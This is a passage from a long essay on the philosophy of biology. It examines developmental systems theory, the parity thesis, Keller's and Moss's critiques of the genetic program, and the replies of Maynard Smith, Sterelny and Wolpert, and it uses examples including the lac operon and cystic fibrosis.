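Biologists who followed Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, which get copied, from vehicles, which live, die and help the replicators get copied. Genes were the replicators and bodies were the vehicles. Griffiths and Gray gave both roles to the life cycle, the repeating sequence from egg to hatchling to nesting adult to egg. Their later paper, *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, begins from the usual conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some of the variations affect survival and reproduction, and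 offspring inherit some of those variations. None of these conditions refers to genes. Textbooks define evolution as change in gene frequency only because they also assume that inheritance is genetic.

Griffiths and Gray used imprinting to show what the presumption leaves out. Suppose birds of some species grow up to nest in the kind of tree in which they hatched. One female happens to nest in a different kind, where more of her chicks survive. Her daughters and their daughters nest in that kind too, and before long most of the population descends from her. Selection has favored her lineage over others, even though the lineages need not differ genetically.

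The birds' capacity to imprint may have evolved by selection on genes, but both lineages have that capacity, so it cannot explain why one of them replaced the other. A stronger objection to the example is that imprinting gives selection few alternatives to act on. John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sussex, and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished in 1995 between limited heredity, in which only a few alternatives can be passed on, and unlimited heredity. A bird has a handful of kinds of tree to choose from, whereas a stretch of DNA only 100 bases long has 4<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, and a cell can copy any of them. The imprinting example shows that selection can act on differences that are not genetic, but not that it could have built a wing or an eye out of such differences.

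### The argument for parity

Proponents of developmental systems theory do not dispute that triplets of bases specify amino acids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* separates this basic theory of how cells copy and use DNA from a much larger claim, that genes direct all life processes by providing the information that specifies how organisms develop and function. It comments that the larger claim is detached from experimental practice and still lacks a rigorous formulation. Oyama, Griffiths and Gray opposed the larger claim with what philosophers now call the parity thesis. Their argument can be set out as follows:

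1. If genes direct development and other causes merely support it, then genes must have some property that makes them directors and that the other causes lack.
2. The properties usually proposed are that genes carry information about the outcome, that offspring inherit them and that differences in them make a difference to the outcome.
3. Whenever one of these properties is defined so that genes have it, some other causes of development have it too.
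4. Nobody has identified a further property that does better.
5. So there is no principled distinction that gives genes, and only genes, a directing role.

The case for the third premise has to be made property by property. Information in its mathematical sense is a matter of how much one thing reveals about another. The information that a cause *X* carries about an outcome *Y* is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*),

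where *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the outcome is and *H*(*Y*|*X*) measures how uncertain it remains for someone who knows *X*. Suppose that half of a batch of turtle eggs lie in cool sand and become males, while the other half lie in warm sand and become females. Before anyone looks at the sand, the sex of a given egg is a fifty-fifty matter, which is one bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knows the temperature has no uncertainty left, so the sand carries one bit of information about sex. Knowing the egg's DNA does not help, so the DNA carries none.

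If equal numbers of turtle and lizard eggs lie in the same sand, the DNA carries one bit of information about which animal will hatch and the sand carries none. In engineering terms, the source is what varies and the channel is the conditions that stay fixed. Griffiths and Gray argued that a biologist can treat either the genes or everything else as the source, and the rest as the channel, depending on what the experiment varies. The mathematics does not favor DNA, which seems decisive for information in the mathematical sense, but defenders of the program soon replied that they had meant something richer.

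Along with DNA, every animal inherits from its parents a working cell, with membranes and machinery that the DNA cannot make from nothing, and often a place to live. Biologists have since tested several kinds of non-genetic inheritance by experiment. DNA does differ from most of these other resources because its heredity is unlimited, meaning that it can take very many forms, while theirs is limited. But this difference mainly affects how much variety evolution has to work with, and it is not obvious why it would mean that DNA controls the development of a particular embryo.

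Geneticists have the best evidence for the remaining property, making a difference. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group crossed red-eyed female fruit flies with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. They could explain this by tracing two versions of one gene, without knowing what a gene is made of or how a fly makes pigment. The philosopher Kenneth Waters summarized such reasoning in 1994 as the difference principle, which states that differences in a gene cause uniform differences in a trait "in particular genetic and environmental contexts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Differences in temperature do the same, changing the eyes of Lewontin's normal flies by 350 cells. A gene can also cause the difference between red and purple eyes without containing a plan for an eye.

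The parity argument may also have a weakness. Raising the temperature from 15°C to 30°C removes about a third of a fly's eye cells, while the Ultrabar mutation removes about nine-tenths. Two causes can both affect an outcome even if one has a much larger or more finely graded effect, a difference that philosophers later tried to measure under the name of causal specificity. The parity argument treats each property as something a cause either has or lacks, so it doesn't rule out that genes have these properties to an unusual degree, or that only genes have all of them together.

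People also use "parity" for a much weaker claim, that genes and other causes are all necessary. Everyone in the dispute accepts that, including Mayr, and it settles very little. A player piano needs both a bellows and a paper roll to make a sound, but the holes in the roll determine which tune it plays. The parity thesis is the stronger claim that nothing in development determines the result in the way the roll determines the tune. Critics who think the thesis is trivially true usually have the weaker claim in mind, and proponents would be mistaken to support the stronger one merely by listing things an embryo cannot do without.

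The thesis allows that different causes of development play different roles. Griffiths and Robin Knight explained in 1998 that they did not deny the differences between DNA and, say, a membrane, but denied that the roles fall into two kinds, one played only by DNA and the other by everything else. This version is more plausible, and the examples support it. It also leaves room for a different division, with genes and a few other things on one side.

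### Sterelny and the extended replicator

In *The Extended Replicator* (1996), Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison argued that genes represent features of the body in a sense in which most other causes of development do not. They agreed with much of what Griffiths and Gray had said, and accepted that neither the mathematical sense of information nor any simple causal test sets genes apart. On their account, a gene represents an outcome if it exists because earlier copies of it helped to produce that outcome and selection favored them for it. Sunlight helps plants to grow, but it does not exist because it helps them to grow.

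Things other than genes can also meet this criterion. Some animals inherit microorganisms from their parents, for example, and selection may have shaped how the parents pass them on. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison therefore extended Dawkins's category of replicators to include several non-genetic ones, but excluded things like gravity and sunlight. *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* describes them as wanting to follow the developmental systems argument only part of the way.

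Griffiths and Gray replied that everything they described as replicated in evolution would qualify as an extended replicator under their critics' definition, so the definition could not prevent anyone from including too much. They also doubted that thinking in terms of replicators was useful, since a biologist who looks for competing individual replicators is likely to overlook how the parts of a system cooperate. Both sides contributed to *Cycles of Contingency*, a 2001 collection that Oyama, Griffiths and Gray edited. Griffiths and Gray wrote *Darwinism and developmental systems*, and Sterelny wrote *Niche construction, developmental systems, and the extended replicator*.

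The reply is hardest to accept for resources that merely persist. Selection did not shape tree holes for the sake of birds, though it may have shaped a bird's habit of using them. Sterelny and his colleagues seem to have found a real distinction, but it gives little support to Mayr's view that the program is in the DNA, because it groups some non-genetic resources with the genes.

### Maynard Smith on clouds and weather forecasts

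By the late 1990s, Oyama's critique had not changed how most biologists talked about genes. In *On genetic information and genetic coding*, Godfrey-Smith observes that the idea of genes as carriers of meaning had become so uncontroversial in many quarters that it appeared prominently in textbooks, and he gives an example from a widely used one on developmental biology. Maynard Smith (2000) tried to justify this way of talking.

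Maynard Smith compared a cloud with a weather forecast. Someone can learn from either that it is going to rain, but only the forecast has its form because it conveys that information. He thought that genes are like the forecast. A gene has its particular sequence because of the effects that earlier copies had, and past selection played the role of the forecaster who chooses the words. A change in the surroundings may affect an embryo just as much, but it did not arise because of its effect on embryos. In a diagram of development that Dickins (2023) describes in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, Maynard Smith therefore labeled the local environment a "channel condition". He meant that it adds noise to the process but no information.

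He added that genes are symbols, because there is no necessary connection between a gene's sequence and its effects. In the lac operon, for instance, even a substance that the enzyme cannot digest can switch on the enzyme's production, so the signal and the response are connected only because evolution happened to link them.

In *Genetic Information* (2001), Griffiths answered that Maynard Smith's criterion applies equally well to many causes of development other than genes. For example, a fruit fly mother leaves RNA at one end of her egg because, in earlier generations, RNA at that end led to a head at that end. By Maynard Smith's criterion, the RNA therefore carries information about where the head should go. He could reply that the RNA is a copy of one of the mother's genes, but the gene's sequence is the same wherever the RNA ends up, and the RNA's position signals to the embryo's cells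 which end they are at. Arbitrariness doesn't distinguish genes either, since lactose, a sugar, is as arbitrary a signal as the DNA it acts on. Maynard Smith was right that the warmth of the sand is more like the cloud than like the forecast. His criterion separates products of selection from mere circumstances, roughly as Sterelny and his colleagues had done.

Griffiths also objected that Maynard Smith had not shown that developmental biologists study information of this kind. He concluded that calling development the expression of genetic information is misleading on any definition of information. Maynard Smith himself had been cautious on this point. In a passage that Dickins quotes, he says without qualification that DNA codes for the amino acid sequences of proteins, but he warns that DNA and proteins carry a program for building the organism only in "a much less well understood sense".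 He had thus already placed part of the program in proteins, outside the genome.

Dickins uses such passages to argue that the critics were attacking a position nobody held. In his view, evolutionary biologists who wrote as if one gene produced one trait were simplifying on purpose. His example is a model of kittiwakes, seabirds whose chicks sometimes push a sibling out of the nest. Each chick in the model is either an ejector or a huddler. When two ejectors share a nest, each has a 0.5 chance of surviving. When an ejector shares with a huddler, the ejector survives and the huddler dies. Two huddlers both survive. If a fraction *p* of chicks are ejectors and chicks share nests at random, an ejector survives with probability 1 − 0.5*p* and a huddler with probability 1 − *p*. Ejectors therefore do better whenever *p* is above zero, so they spread. Biologists can use this model, which includes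 a gene for ejecting, without believing that the gene contains instructions for building a chick.

Dickins is right about models like this one, and they support Oyama's claim that evolutionary reasoning does not need a genetic program. The arithmetic would be the same if chicks became ejectors through something in the egg or the nest, provided offspring reliably resembled their parents. He is less convincing about Mayr. Dickins stresses that Mayr denied anyone could predict an organism precisely from its DNA. But Mayr offered the program as the actual cause of goal-directedness, not as a simplification of development that let him calculate something else. Without instructions, his account no longer explains what specifies the goal.

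The 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* reported no consensus in the argument about information. Some people considered informational language a crucial advance, others thought almost every use of it in biology was a serious error, and most philosophers who commented were trying to separate the legitimate uses from the rest.

### Whether anyone can study a system that includes so much

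Many biologists had a more practical worry: if a turtle's developmental system includes the beach, the sun and the Earth's gravity, it is hard to see how a researcher could study it. Griffiths and Gray could point to their rule that a resource belongs to the system only if it has an evolutionary explanation or is part of one, and in answering Sterelny they specified where a life cycle begins and ends in space and time. The rule excludes the scar, but it also requires a biologist to know a good deal about a species' past, which is often the hardest thing to find out, before deciding what its developmental system contains.

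Laland and colleagues later faced a similar complaint about their own claim that organisms and environments shape each other's evolution. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner feared that this would leave biologists with a "tangled mess of causation". They replied that researchers in every field have to judge how far back to trace causes, and nobody goes back to the big bang. Biologists already use coupled equations to study sexual selection and the joint evolution of interacting species, in which causes run in both directions. In a model of the peacock's tail, for example, one equation describes how the tail changes and another how the hens' preference changes, and each includes the other's variable.

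This is a good answer about causes that run in both directions, but it works because the researcher has picked two variables and ignored nearly everything else. The evidence for developmental systems theory comes from the same kind of work, in which researchers changed the temperature while holding a fly's genes constant, or changed a gene at a constant temperature. The developmental system is probably best regarded as a reminder of what an experiment leaves out. A biologist who takes this seriously will sometimes vary the nest or the cytoplasm as well as the genes, but can still vary only a few things at a time.

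### Ends without a blueprint

Griffiths and Gray gave up the genetic program but kept natural selection, which preserved much of what biologists wanted from talk of goals. A turtle crawls up the beach because earlier turtles did so and left descendants whose life cycles included the same crawl. The causes of her crawl all come before it, and they include her DNA, the nervous system she developed, and the beach itself. Selection acted on whole life cycles, and those that ended without eggs in the sand were not repeated. This history also distinguishes a turtle from a stone falling down a well, because the stone's fall does not depend on earlier stones having fallen and left descendants.

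Mayr had wanted the program to specify the goal as well, but nothing in a developmental system contains a description of an adult turtle. Griffiths and Gray use evolutionary history to distinguish some outcomes from mere by-products. Turtles evolved to lay eggs on beaches but not to crush crabs on the way, although they may do both on the same night. This makes the distinction that Mayr had trouble making, but it relies on the past, which he had declared immaterial to whether a process is goal-directed. On this account, a turtle that formed by chance, identical to a real one molecule for molecule, would crawl up the beach in the same way but have no goal in doing so. Some philosophers accept that consequence, while others see it as a reason to look for goals in what the animal is doing now.

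Evolutionary history also doesn't explain how a process gets back on course. Selection may explain why amphibians have limb buds that recover from damage. But when an experimenter took a bud apart and put its cells back in a lump, the cells still made a leg, and saying that the developmental system reconstructs the leg only restates that result. Explaining it requires finding the particular signals that pass between the cells, whether or not the genome contains a program.

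## Keller and Moss on where the program is, 1992 to 2003

By the early 1990s, molecular biologists had begun to identify many of the signals that pass between an embryo's cells and switch their genes on and off. Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science at MIT, thought the language of genetic programs that biologists used to report these discoveries no longer fitted them. Lenny Moss, a cell biologist turned philosopher, agreed. Keller allowed that development might follow a program but denied that the program is in the DNA, while Moss argued that a gene can predict a trait without containing instructions for making it.

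### How genes came to be in charge

In *Rethinking the Meaning of Genetic Determinism*, Keller (1993) traced the genetic program to a way of talking about genes that is older than computers. Nineteenth-century biologists used "heredity" both for what passes from parents to offspring and for its development into an adult. In the 1920s Thomas Hunt Morgan and his fellow fruit fly geneticists separated the two. Morgan could trace eye colors through his crosses without knowing how a gene is connected with the trait it affects, and he wrote in 1926 that his theory did not cover that connection.

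Yet the same geneticists assumed that genes control development. In 1924 Morgan described the cytoplasm's contribution as almost entirely under the influence of the genes, and therefore in a sense "indifferent". In 1926 his student Hermann Muller called the gene the basis of life and most of the rest of the cell a by-product. Keller called this way of talking the "discourse of gene action". Nobody could say what the action consisted of. Keller thinks this helped the geneticists, because they could credit genes with development without having to study how development happens.

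Embryologists objected that if all of an animal's cells have the same genes, and genes alone direct development, nothing would make the cells become different. Morgan raised the same objection in 1934 and sketched an answer, which Keller quotes at length in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences* (2015). The protoplasm, the living substance of the cell, differs from one part of the egg to another. Morgan suggested that these differences affect which genes are active, and that the active genes then change the protoplasm. Later research has largely supported him, but few geneticists took up the suggestion. In 1932 Alfred Sturtevant had already replaced the question of how an egg becomes an animal with the question of how genes produce their effects. Biologists could study that question without embryos. George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied it in a bread mold, and around 1940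 they proposed that each gene makes one enzyme.

Keller argues that this way of talking also affected which experiments people did. Her best example is the maternal-effect mutation, which disrupts a fruit fly's eggs but not the fly herself, as the loss of *bicoid* does. In the early 1970s Alan Garen and others began to study such mutants closely and found that cytoplasm from a normal egg could rescue a defective one. A few years later Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and her colleagues greatly extended this work. Yet geneticists had been collecting maternal-effect mutants since early in the century, and embryologists had used the micromanipulator, the instrument for such delicate operations, in the 1930s. Keller concludes that geneticists had lacked a motive to do these experiments earlier, because they thought of the cytoplasm as passive material. They even preferred to call these cases "delayed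 inheritance".

It is hard to prove why people did not do an experiment. The work was laborious, and Keller acknowledges that fruit fly embryos were exceedingly difficult to study, though she thinks biologists had largely overcome that difficulty by the early 1950s. She also suggests, with less evidence, that American geneticists took the cytoplasm less seriously because they associated it with the egg, and so with women, and with their German rivals in embryology. The name "delayed inheritance" had some basis, since the mutation is in one of the mother's genes.

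The mutants show that the embryo's own DNA does not control development alone. A defender of the genetic program could reply that the mother's DNA arranged the cytoplasm, but it did so inside her cells, which descended from another egg with its own cytoplasm. Tracing an animal's ancestry further back does not lead to a generation in which DNA worked alone. Keller quotes Richard Lewontin's 1992 remark that nobody calls the Eastman Kodak factory a place where photographs reproduce themselves, although it makes copies of them, and that DNA likewise depends on proteins to copy it.

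### What a reel of tape can hold

The phrase "genetic program" combines the claim that development follows a program, a plan that exists beforehand, with the claim that this plan is written in the DNA sequence. In *Decoding the Genetic Program* (2000), Keller argued that the second claim is misleading at best and false at worst. If there are instructions for development at all, she wrote, they are spread throughout the fertilized egg, or at least are not all in the DNA.

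Keller attributed the mistake to confusing two distinctions. Computer users distinguish a program from the data it works on. Biologists distinguish genetic causes from epigenetic ones, by which she meant everything else that acts in development. People who speak of a genetic program assume that the two distinctions match, with genetic causes giving instructions and epigenetic ones only receiving them.

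The lac operon is a good test of this assumption. The enzyme gene's sequence resembles data, since the cell simply converts it from bases into amino acids. The operator, also a stretch of DNA, resembles part of an instruction, because it helps determine whether the conversion happens. But it does nothing without the repressor, a protein, which is just as much a part of the instruction. The amount of lactose in the cell is more like data. So both the data-like and the instruction-like parts of the system are partly in the DNA and partly outside it.

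The example also counts against calling DNA the data instead of the program. As Peluffo points out, the program that François Jacob and Jacques Monod described in 1961 was only the part of the genome that coordinates the use of the rest, so it does not correspond to what Keller and other critics call data. Keller's more cautious claim that not all the instructions are in the DNA fits the operator better.

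The genetic program, Jacob wrote in 1970, "equates the genetic material of an egg with the magnetic tape of a computer" (quoted in Nicholson 2014, *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*). This comparison is weak because a magnetic tape can hold data as well as instructions. Suppose a company in 1970 has its payroll program on one reel and its employees' hours on another. Changing the second reel changes every paycheck, though it contains only numbers. Someone who knew only that a new reel produced new paychecks could not tell whether it held the program or the hours. Similarly, the fact that a change in DNA changes the animal does not show whether DNA contains the instructions for development or something the instructions work on.

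*Bacteria as computers making computers* rejects the distinction between program and data. It compares a cell with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads symbols from a tape and changes its state according to what it reads, and holds that the program in such a machine is no different from the data on the tape. This is a fair point about computers, since the code a programmer writes is itself input to the software that runs it. But it doesn't help Ernst Mayr, who needed DNA to be the program in a sense that made it the source of an organism's goals. If "program" means only whatever is on the tape, calling DNA a program no longer explains where those goals come from.

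Keller found a similar confusion in the word "code". Francis Crick used it in the strict sense, for the matching of bases to amino acids, and she thinks this sense has held up remarkably well. Schrödinger's "code-script" was supposed to specify an entire organism. The textbook statement that DNA encodes hereditary information could have either meaning, so students may take the strong evidence for the protein code as evidence for a code for the animal. "Information" had the same problem. By Claude Shannon's mathematical measure, a mutant's DNA contains as much information as a healthy organism's, however disabling the mutation, and biologists had recognized by 1952 that this measure did not suit their needs. Keller argues that James Watson and Crick were using a metaphor when they wrote of "genetical information" in 1953.

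Keller later changed her mind about part of this history. In 2002 she argued that talk of a genetic program took over once molecular biologists knew what a gene was and "gene action" had lost its useful vagueness. By 2015 she thought that talk of gene action had never disappeared and had continued to shape talk of a genetic program.

### The developmental program

The suggestion that the program might be somewhere other than the DNA was almost as old as the idea of a genetic program. In *Cybernetics and Development* (1966), Michael Apter compared genes to subroutines, pieces of code that a larger program calls. The cytoplasm would then be more like the main program, which determines what happens and in what order. On this view, DNA contains instructions but not the plan of development.

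Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel went further in a 1990 paper on whether DNA is program or data. In a passage Keller quotes, they proposed treating DNA "as data to a parallel computing network", which they located in the geometrical and biochemical structure of the whole cell. An ordinary program works through a list of steps, whereas a parallel network carries out many operations at once, more like a cell with its thousands of simultaneous reactions. On this view, the arrangement of the cell's contents, such as the position of the *bicoid* RNA in a fruit fly's egg, also has a role in the computation.

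The biologist H. F. Nijhout wanted to drop the comparison with programs. In *Metaphors and the role of genes in development*, also from 1990, he described genes as suppliers of the material that development needs. He held that even regulatory genes only help get the material to the right place at the right time. Keller thought this might be going too far, and she seems to have been right, because getting the material to the right place at the right time is a large part of what people mean by controlling development.

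In her 2000 book *The Century of the Gene*, Keller followed Apter, and Atlan and Koppel, in speaking of a developmental program that belongs to the egg or the organism as a whole. Her view resembles the developmental systems theory of Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, but she gave the cell a special place, whereas they drew no boundary around the egg, in keeping with the parity thesis. She titled her contribution to their 2001 collection *Cycles of Contingency* "Beyond the Gene but Beneath the Skin".

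A turtle's egg shows why somemight draw the line there. The egg can still produce a turtle if a keeper moves it from the beach to an incubator at the same temperature, because anything that supplies enough warmth, moisture and air can replace the sand. Nobody has a comparable substitute for the egg's living contents, in which thousands of kinds of molecule are already in place and interacting. This difference is practical rather than absolute, since a mammal's embryo needs something much more particular than warm sand. Keller later gave the boundary less weight. In 2015 she described the genome as a reactive system whose signals come from the cell but reflect what happens outside the cell and the organism. She concluded that it makes no sense to divide the influences on development into genetic and environmental ones.

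A more serious problem for the developmental program is that if its instructions are spread through the whole egg, it is not clear what is left for them to instruct. A program is normally much shorter than a full description of what the computer does when it runs. A two-line program can print a million even numbers because the numbers follow a simple rule. According to the review of her book in American Scientist (2001), Keller even questioned whether anyone could compress development into a meaningful algorithm. If nobody can, a complete statement of the program would be little more than a complete description of the egg and its behavior.

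Others concede the same point but are less enthusiastic about the program metaphor. *Biophysics and systems biology* argues that DNA is better seen as a database, and that anyone who wants to save the program has to distribute it between the tape and the machine. Nicholson rejects the program model altogether. Keller's version does meet Mayr's first requirement, a material cause that exists before the process begins. But if the program is the egg, saying that it leads to a turtle restates what needed explaining and does not identify anything in the egg that makes the adult turtle its goal. Mayr restated the problem in much the same way when he called each stage of an embryo the program for the next.

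### The gene for cystic fibrosis

Moss's *A Kernel of Truth?* (1992) also begins with Mayr, citing his claims that the genetic program remains unchanged while it "sends out its instructions to the body", and that it can supervise its own replication and that of cells and whole organisms. Moss asked whether anything fitting this description exists or whether it is only a convenient fiction. He had worked on mouse mammary gland cells, and he cited several experiments with them. Researchers had grown the cells on collagen, a protein that surrounds them in the body. They found that the collagen affects the cells' form and their use of the gene for casein, a milk protein, without changing the DNA sequence.

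In his 2003 book *What Genes Can't Do*, Moss explained why the program nevertheless seems so plausible. Talbott (2004), in *Genesis of the Gene*, retells one of his examples. People readily say that someone has a father's gene for stubbornness, but nobody claims to have a father's oligosaccharide for it, even though these sugars are also in every cell. Moss thought that genes seem so different because biologists use the word "gene" for two things, which he called Gene-P and Gene-D.

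A Gene-P is a gene defined by the trait it predicts, whatever its molecular sequence. A Gene-D is a gene defined by its molecular sequence, which cells use as a template for making RNA and proteins. It is one of many developmental resources and does not fix any trait by itself. In *Lenny Moss*, Love (2006) summarizes Moss's book as tracing Gene-P to preformationism and Gene-D to epigenesis. Using a Gene-P means speaking as if the trait were already in the germ, which does no harm as long as the purpose is prediction.

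Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs and other organs with thick mucus, shows the difference. About one white person in 25 carries a defective copy of the gene and stays healthy, according to *Universal strategy for preimplantation genetic testing for cystic fibrosis*. If two carriers have a child, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting two defective copies and having the disease. A clinic that tests embryos for "the cystic fibrosis gene" relies on this prediction, so it is using the gene as a Gene-P. The prediction doesn't require knowing what the normal gene does, and it doesn't depend on one particular sequence. By 2019 researchers had recorded more than 2,000 variants of the gene and counted 383 mutations that cause the disease, all of which count as the gene for cystic fibrosis for the purpose of prediction.

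As a Gene-D, the cystic fibrosis gene is a stretch of DNA on chromosome 7, called *CFTR*, that serves as the template for a protein. The protein is a channel that lets chloride, a component of table salt, through the membrane of cells that line the airways, the pancreas and other organs. Without working channels, these organs' secretions become too thick. The DNA sequence contains no description of mucus or lungs, and the effect of a missing channel depends on where the cell is. In the lungs the thick mucus leads to infections, in the male reproductive tract it can cause infertility, and in sweat glands the missing channel makes the sweat saltier.

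The outcome also varies between individuals and species. Some patients have only mild trouble with the pancreas and airways, while others die of the disease. *Advances in pig models of human diseases* reports that about 15 percent of human patients are born with a blocked bowel. When researchers deleted *CFTR* in pigs, every affected piglet had the blockage. The comparison is imperfect because many patients have a damaged gene rather than a missing one. But even when the template is completely absent, the outcome depends on the kind of body that lacks it.

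Each concept is legitimate, but people make a mistake when they combine the two. Doctors can predict cystic fibrosis from a gene, and molecular biologists have located that gene and shown that it is a coded molecule. It does not follow that the molecule contains a code for the disease. It codes for a protein, and the inference leaves out everything that happens between the protein and the disease. Few people would make this mistake about cystic fibrosis, since nobody supposes that DNA contains a plan for thick mucus, but it is easier to make about a healthy trait. A biologist who finds that a mutation prevents an eye from forming may call the normal gene the instructions for making an eye, although the evidence is of the same kind.

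Moss argued that for a molecule really to contain a trait, genes would have to "provide their own instructions for use". The DNA would have to specify when and where cells make the chloride channel, how they modify it, and where in the cell they send it. Words like "program" and "blueprint" suggest that it does all this. In Moss's view, kinds of organisms usually differ in when and where their cells use a template and what happens to the product, and seldom in whether the template is present.

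Keller (2002), in *The century of the gene*, connected this point with the newly sequenced human genome, which turned out to have only about a third more genes than a roundworm's. She thought the difference between people and worms must depend on how cells use the DNA. The gene count is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it leaves out DNA that controls the use of genes, like the operator in the lac operon. DNA therefore contains some of the instructions for its own use, though Moss was right that it doesn't contain all of them.

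### Doubts about the two genes

In a largely favorable review of Moss's *What Genes Can't Do*, Kaplan (2003) accepted that biologists often confuse markers for traits with DNA sequences. He was not convinced that the two concepts had been as separate in the past as Moss's history requires. Morgan and his colleagues already hoped that the genes they mapped would tell them something about development and evolution. Later, Seymour Benzer, Jeffrey Hall and others studied the *period* gene, which affects the daily rhythms of fruit flies. From early on they wanted to know what the gene did for the fly, not just to find a statistical marker that worked in one laboratory population. Kaplan therefore thinks that careful talk of a "gene for" something may refer to neither Gene-P nor Gene-D, and need not involve the confusion Moss described.

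This is a good objection to Moss's history, but it weakens his argument about inference less, because that argument does not depend on when the two concepts arose or whether anyone held either of them in a pure form. Even if a researcher has excellent reasons to look for a gene's role in development, the fact that the gene predicts a trait does not show that it contains instructions for the trait. The distinction remains useful, and *The Organism as a System* (2026) draws it in similar terms, noting that genes began as a tool for tracking differences between individuals and still serve that purpose in clinical testing.

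### Membranes and tumors

Kaplan places Moss within developmental systems theory but notes that he argued from unfamiliar evidence, the messy details of cell biology. Moss's main example was the membranes that divide a cell into compartments. They control where proteins go, so they affect what a gene's product can do. A cell cannot make these membranes from DNA and loose chemicals alone.

The chloride channel shows why. As the cell assembles the protein, part of the growing chain attaches to a membrane inside the cell, and proteins already in that membrane thread the chain into it. Small bubbles of membrane later pinch off and carry the channel toward the cell's surface, where matching proteins on the bubble and its destination help the two fuse. The threading proteins entered the membrane the same way, with the help of earlier ones. When a cell divides, each daughter receives some of the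 existing membrane and adds to it. Moss therefore calls membranes "necessary and irreplaceable templates of their own production and reproduction". An animal inherits its first membranes from its mother through the egg.

If Moss is right, the cell stores no description of which membranes go where, because the existing arrangement guides the next one. He used this against Schrödinger, who had thought living things could remain so orderly only if a stable, crystal-like molecule carried the order from one generation to the next. Moss replied that order is distributed over several interdependent systems, none of which is the program for the rest.

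Membranes determine where the products of genes end up. A defender of the genetic program who compares them to a computer's casing, which every program needs and no program explains, therefore underrates them. But a template for more membrane of the same kind does not explain why a turtle differs from a lizard. Kaplan credits Moss with evidence that cells can inherit changes in their structure without a change in DNA, and that such changes may play a part in the formation of new species, though he wanted a more thorough review of that evidence. The argument about membranes shows that DNA does not specify the cell, but not how much of the difference between one animal and another comes from DNA.

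Moss made his most ambitious use of cell biology in a 56-page review of cancer research. Most researchers held that cancer begins inside a cell, as mutations accumulate in genes that normally control division. Moss argued that it often begins when the organization of a tissue breaks down. In his view, cells then adapt to their disturbed surroundings, and many of the genetic changes found in tumors result from the breakdown rather than cause it. He had seen in his work on mammary cells how much a cell's behavior depends on what it touches, so this was a natural idea for him to pursue.

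The evidence is divided. In chronic myeloid leukemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and create an abnormal gene. The drug imatinib, which blocks the protein made from that gene, controls the disease in most patients, so at least one cancer depends heavily on a particular genetic change. But biologists have since found many cancer-associated mutations in skin that looks and behaves normally, which suggests that such mutations are often not enough to cause cancer. The 2025 paper *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* still criticizes the field for centering its thinking on DNA and its mutations.

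Moss's case against the genetic program doesn't depend on whether cancers begin with mutations. Even if they all did, we could predict a tumor from the mutated gene, as we can predict thick mucus from a defective *CFTR* gene, but the gene would not contain a plan for the tumor.

### Wolpert's argument from evolution

Moss thought biologists had stopped asking how an organism achieves its adapted form because they assumed that a program produces the form and natural selection produces the program. He called this shift the "phylogenetic turn" (phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a species). He complained that modern biologists had moved purpose out of the organism, where Aristotle had found it, and into selection.

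Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, clearly stated the view that Moss opposed. In *Our genes* (2001), his review of *The Century of the Gene* for Times Higher Education, he agreed that genes are passive, and even boring compared with proteins, "the true wizards and workhorses of the cell". He wrote that every developmental biologist knows that genes and proteins interact in complex networks, and he granted that nobody yet understood very well why embryos develop so reliably. But he could not see why any of this meant that genes are not a program for development.

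Wolpert had a good answer to one of Keller's arguments. Researchers had disabled genes in mice that they expected to be essential, and quite often saw no obvious effect. Wolpert replied that an effect may appear only under the right conditions, as with some yeast genes that matter only in very acid surroundings. He joked that one would have to take the mice to the opera to see whether they could still tell Mozart from Wagner. A mouse that seems normal in a comfortable cage is indeed poor evidence that the disabled gene does nothing. But it does suggest that development can often reach its usual end without one of its usual genes, and neither Keller nor Wolpert claimed to explain this.

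Wolpert's main argument came from evolution, which he thought Keller had virtually ignored. He wrote that only changes in genes bring about the changes in development that make species differ. He also wrote that DNA codes for proteins and is the only molecule in the cell that replicates. For such reasons, he concluded, "genes do indeed provide the embryo with a developmental programme".

Even if every evolutionary difference between turtles and lizards began as a change in DNA, it would not follow, as Wolpert inferred, that DNA contains the directions for development. Developmental systems theorists would also dispute his premise that only genetic changes matter in evolution. If a company never altered its payroll program, every difference between one month's paychecks and the next would come from the tape of hours worked, yet the tape would contain no instructions. Wolpert had shown, at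 most, that DNA is the part that varies and lasts. His inference takes the step from prediction to instruction that Moss rejected. Cystic fibrosis, which Wolpert cited as a well-defined defect in a single gene, fits Moss's account at least as well as his.

Wolpert also described Keller as resisting the idea that genes are causes at all. Collier points out in *The Century of the Gene* that some critical reviews gave this impression, but that she was very clear that genes are important. She and Wolpert agreed on most of the biology. They disagreed about whether genes should be called the program, given that they make such a difference to the result but depend on the rest of the cell for every effect they have. Wolpert had once been closer to Keller's side. In 1965, the year before *Cybernetics and Development* appeared, he and Apter published a paper on whether information theory applies to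 embryos.

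## Experiments on what the genome fixes

Experiments can narrow the disagreement between Keller and Wolpert over whether genes deserve to be called a program, though they may not settle it, because the two agreed on most of the biology. Researchers can change an organism's DNA and leave the rest of the cell alone, or keep the DNA and change the cell or its surroundings, and then see whether the result depends on the DNA or on what was around it.

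Such an experiment can bear on three different claims. The genome makes a difference to a trait if changing the DNA, with everything else the same, changes the trait. It is sufficient for the trait if that DNA produces it in any cell that can use the DNA. It directs development if it contains a specification of the result that the rest of the cell only carries out, as Mayr thought. Nicholson notes that a program can move to another machine and run there in the same way, so if a genome is this kind of program, it should build the same organism in another species' egg. That result would not prove Mayr right, though, because data can also be moved between machines and give the same result. The company's tape of working hours, which is data and not a program, would give the same paychecks on a second payroll computer.

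### Reversed rows in Paramecium

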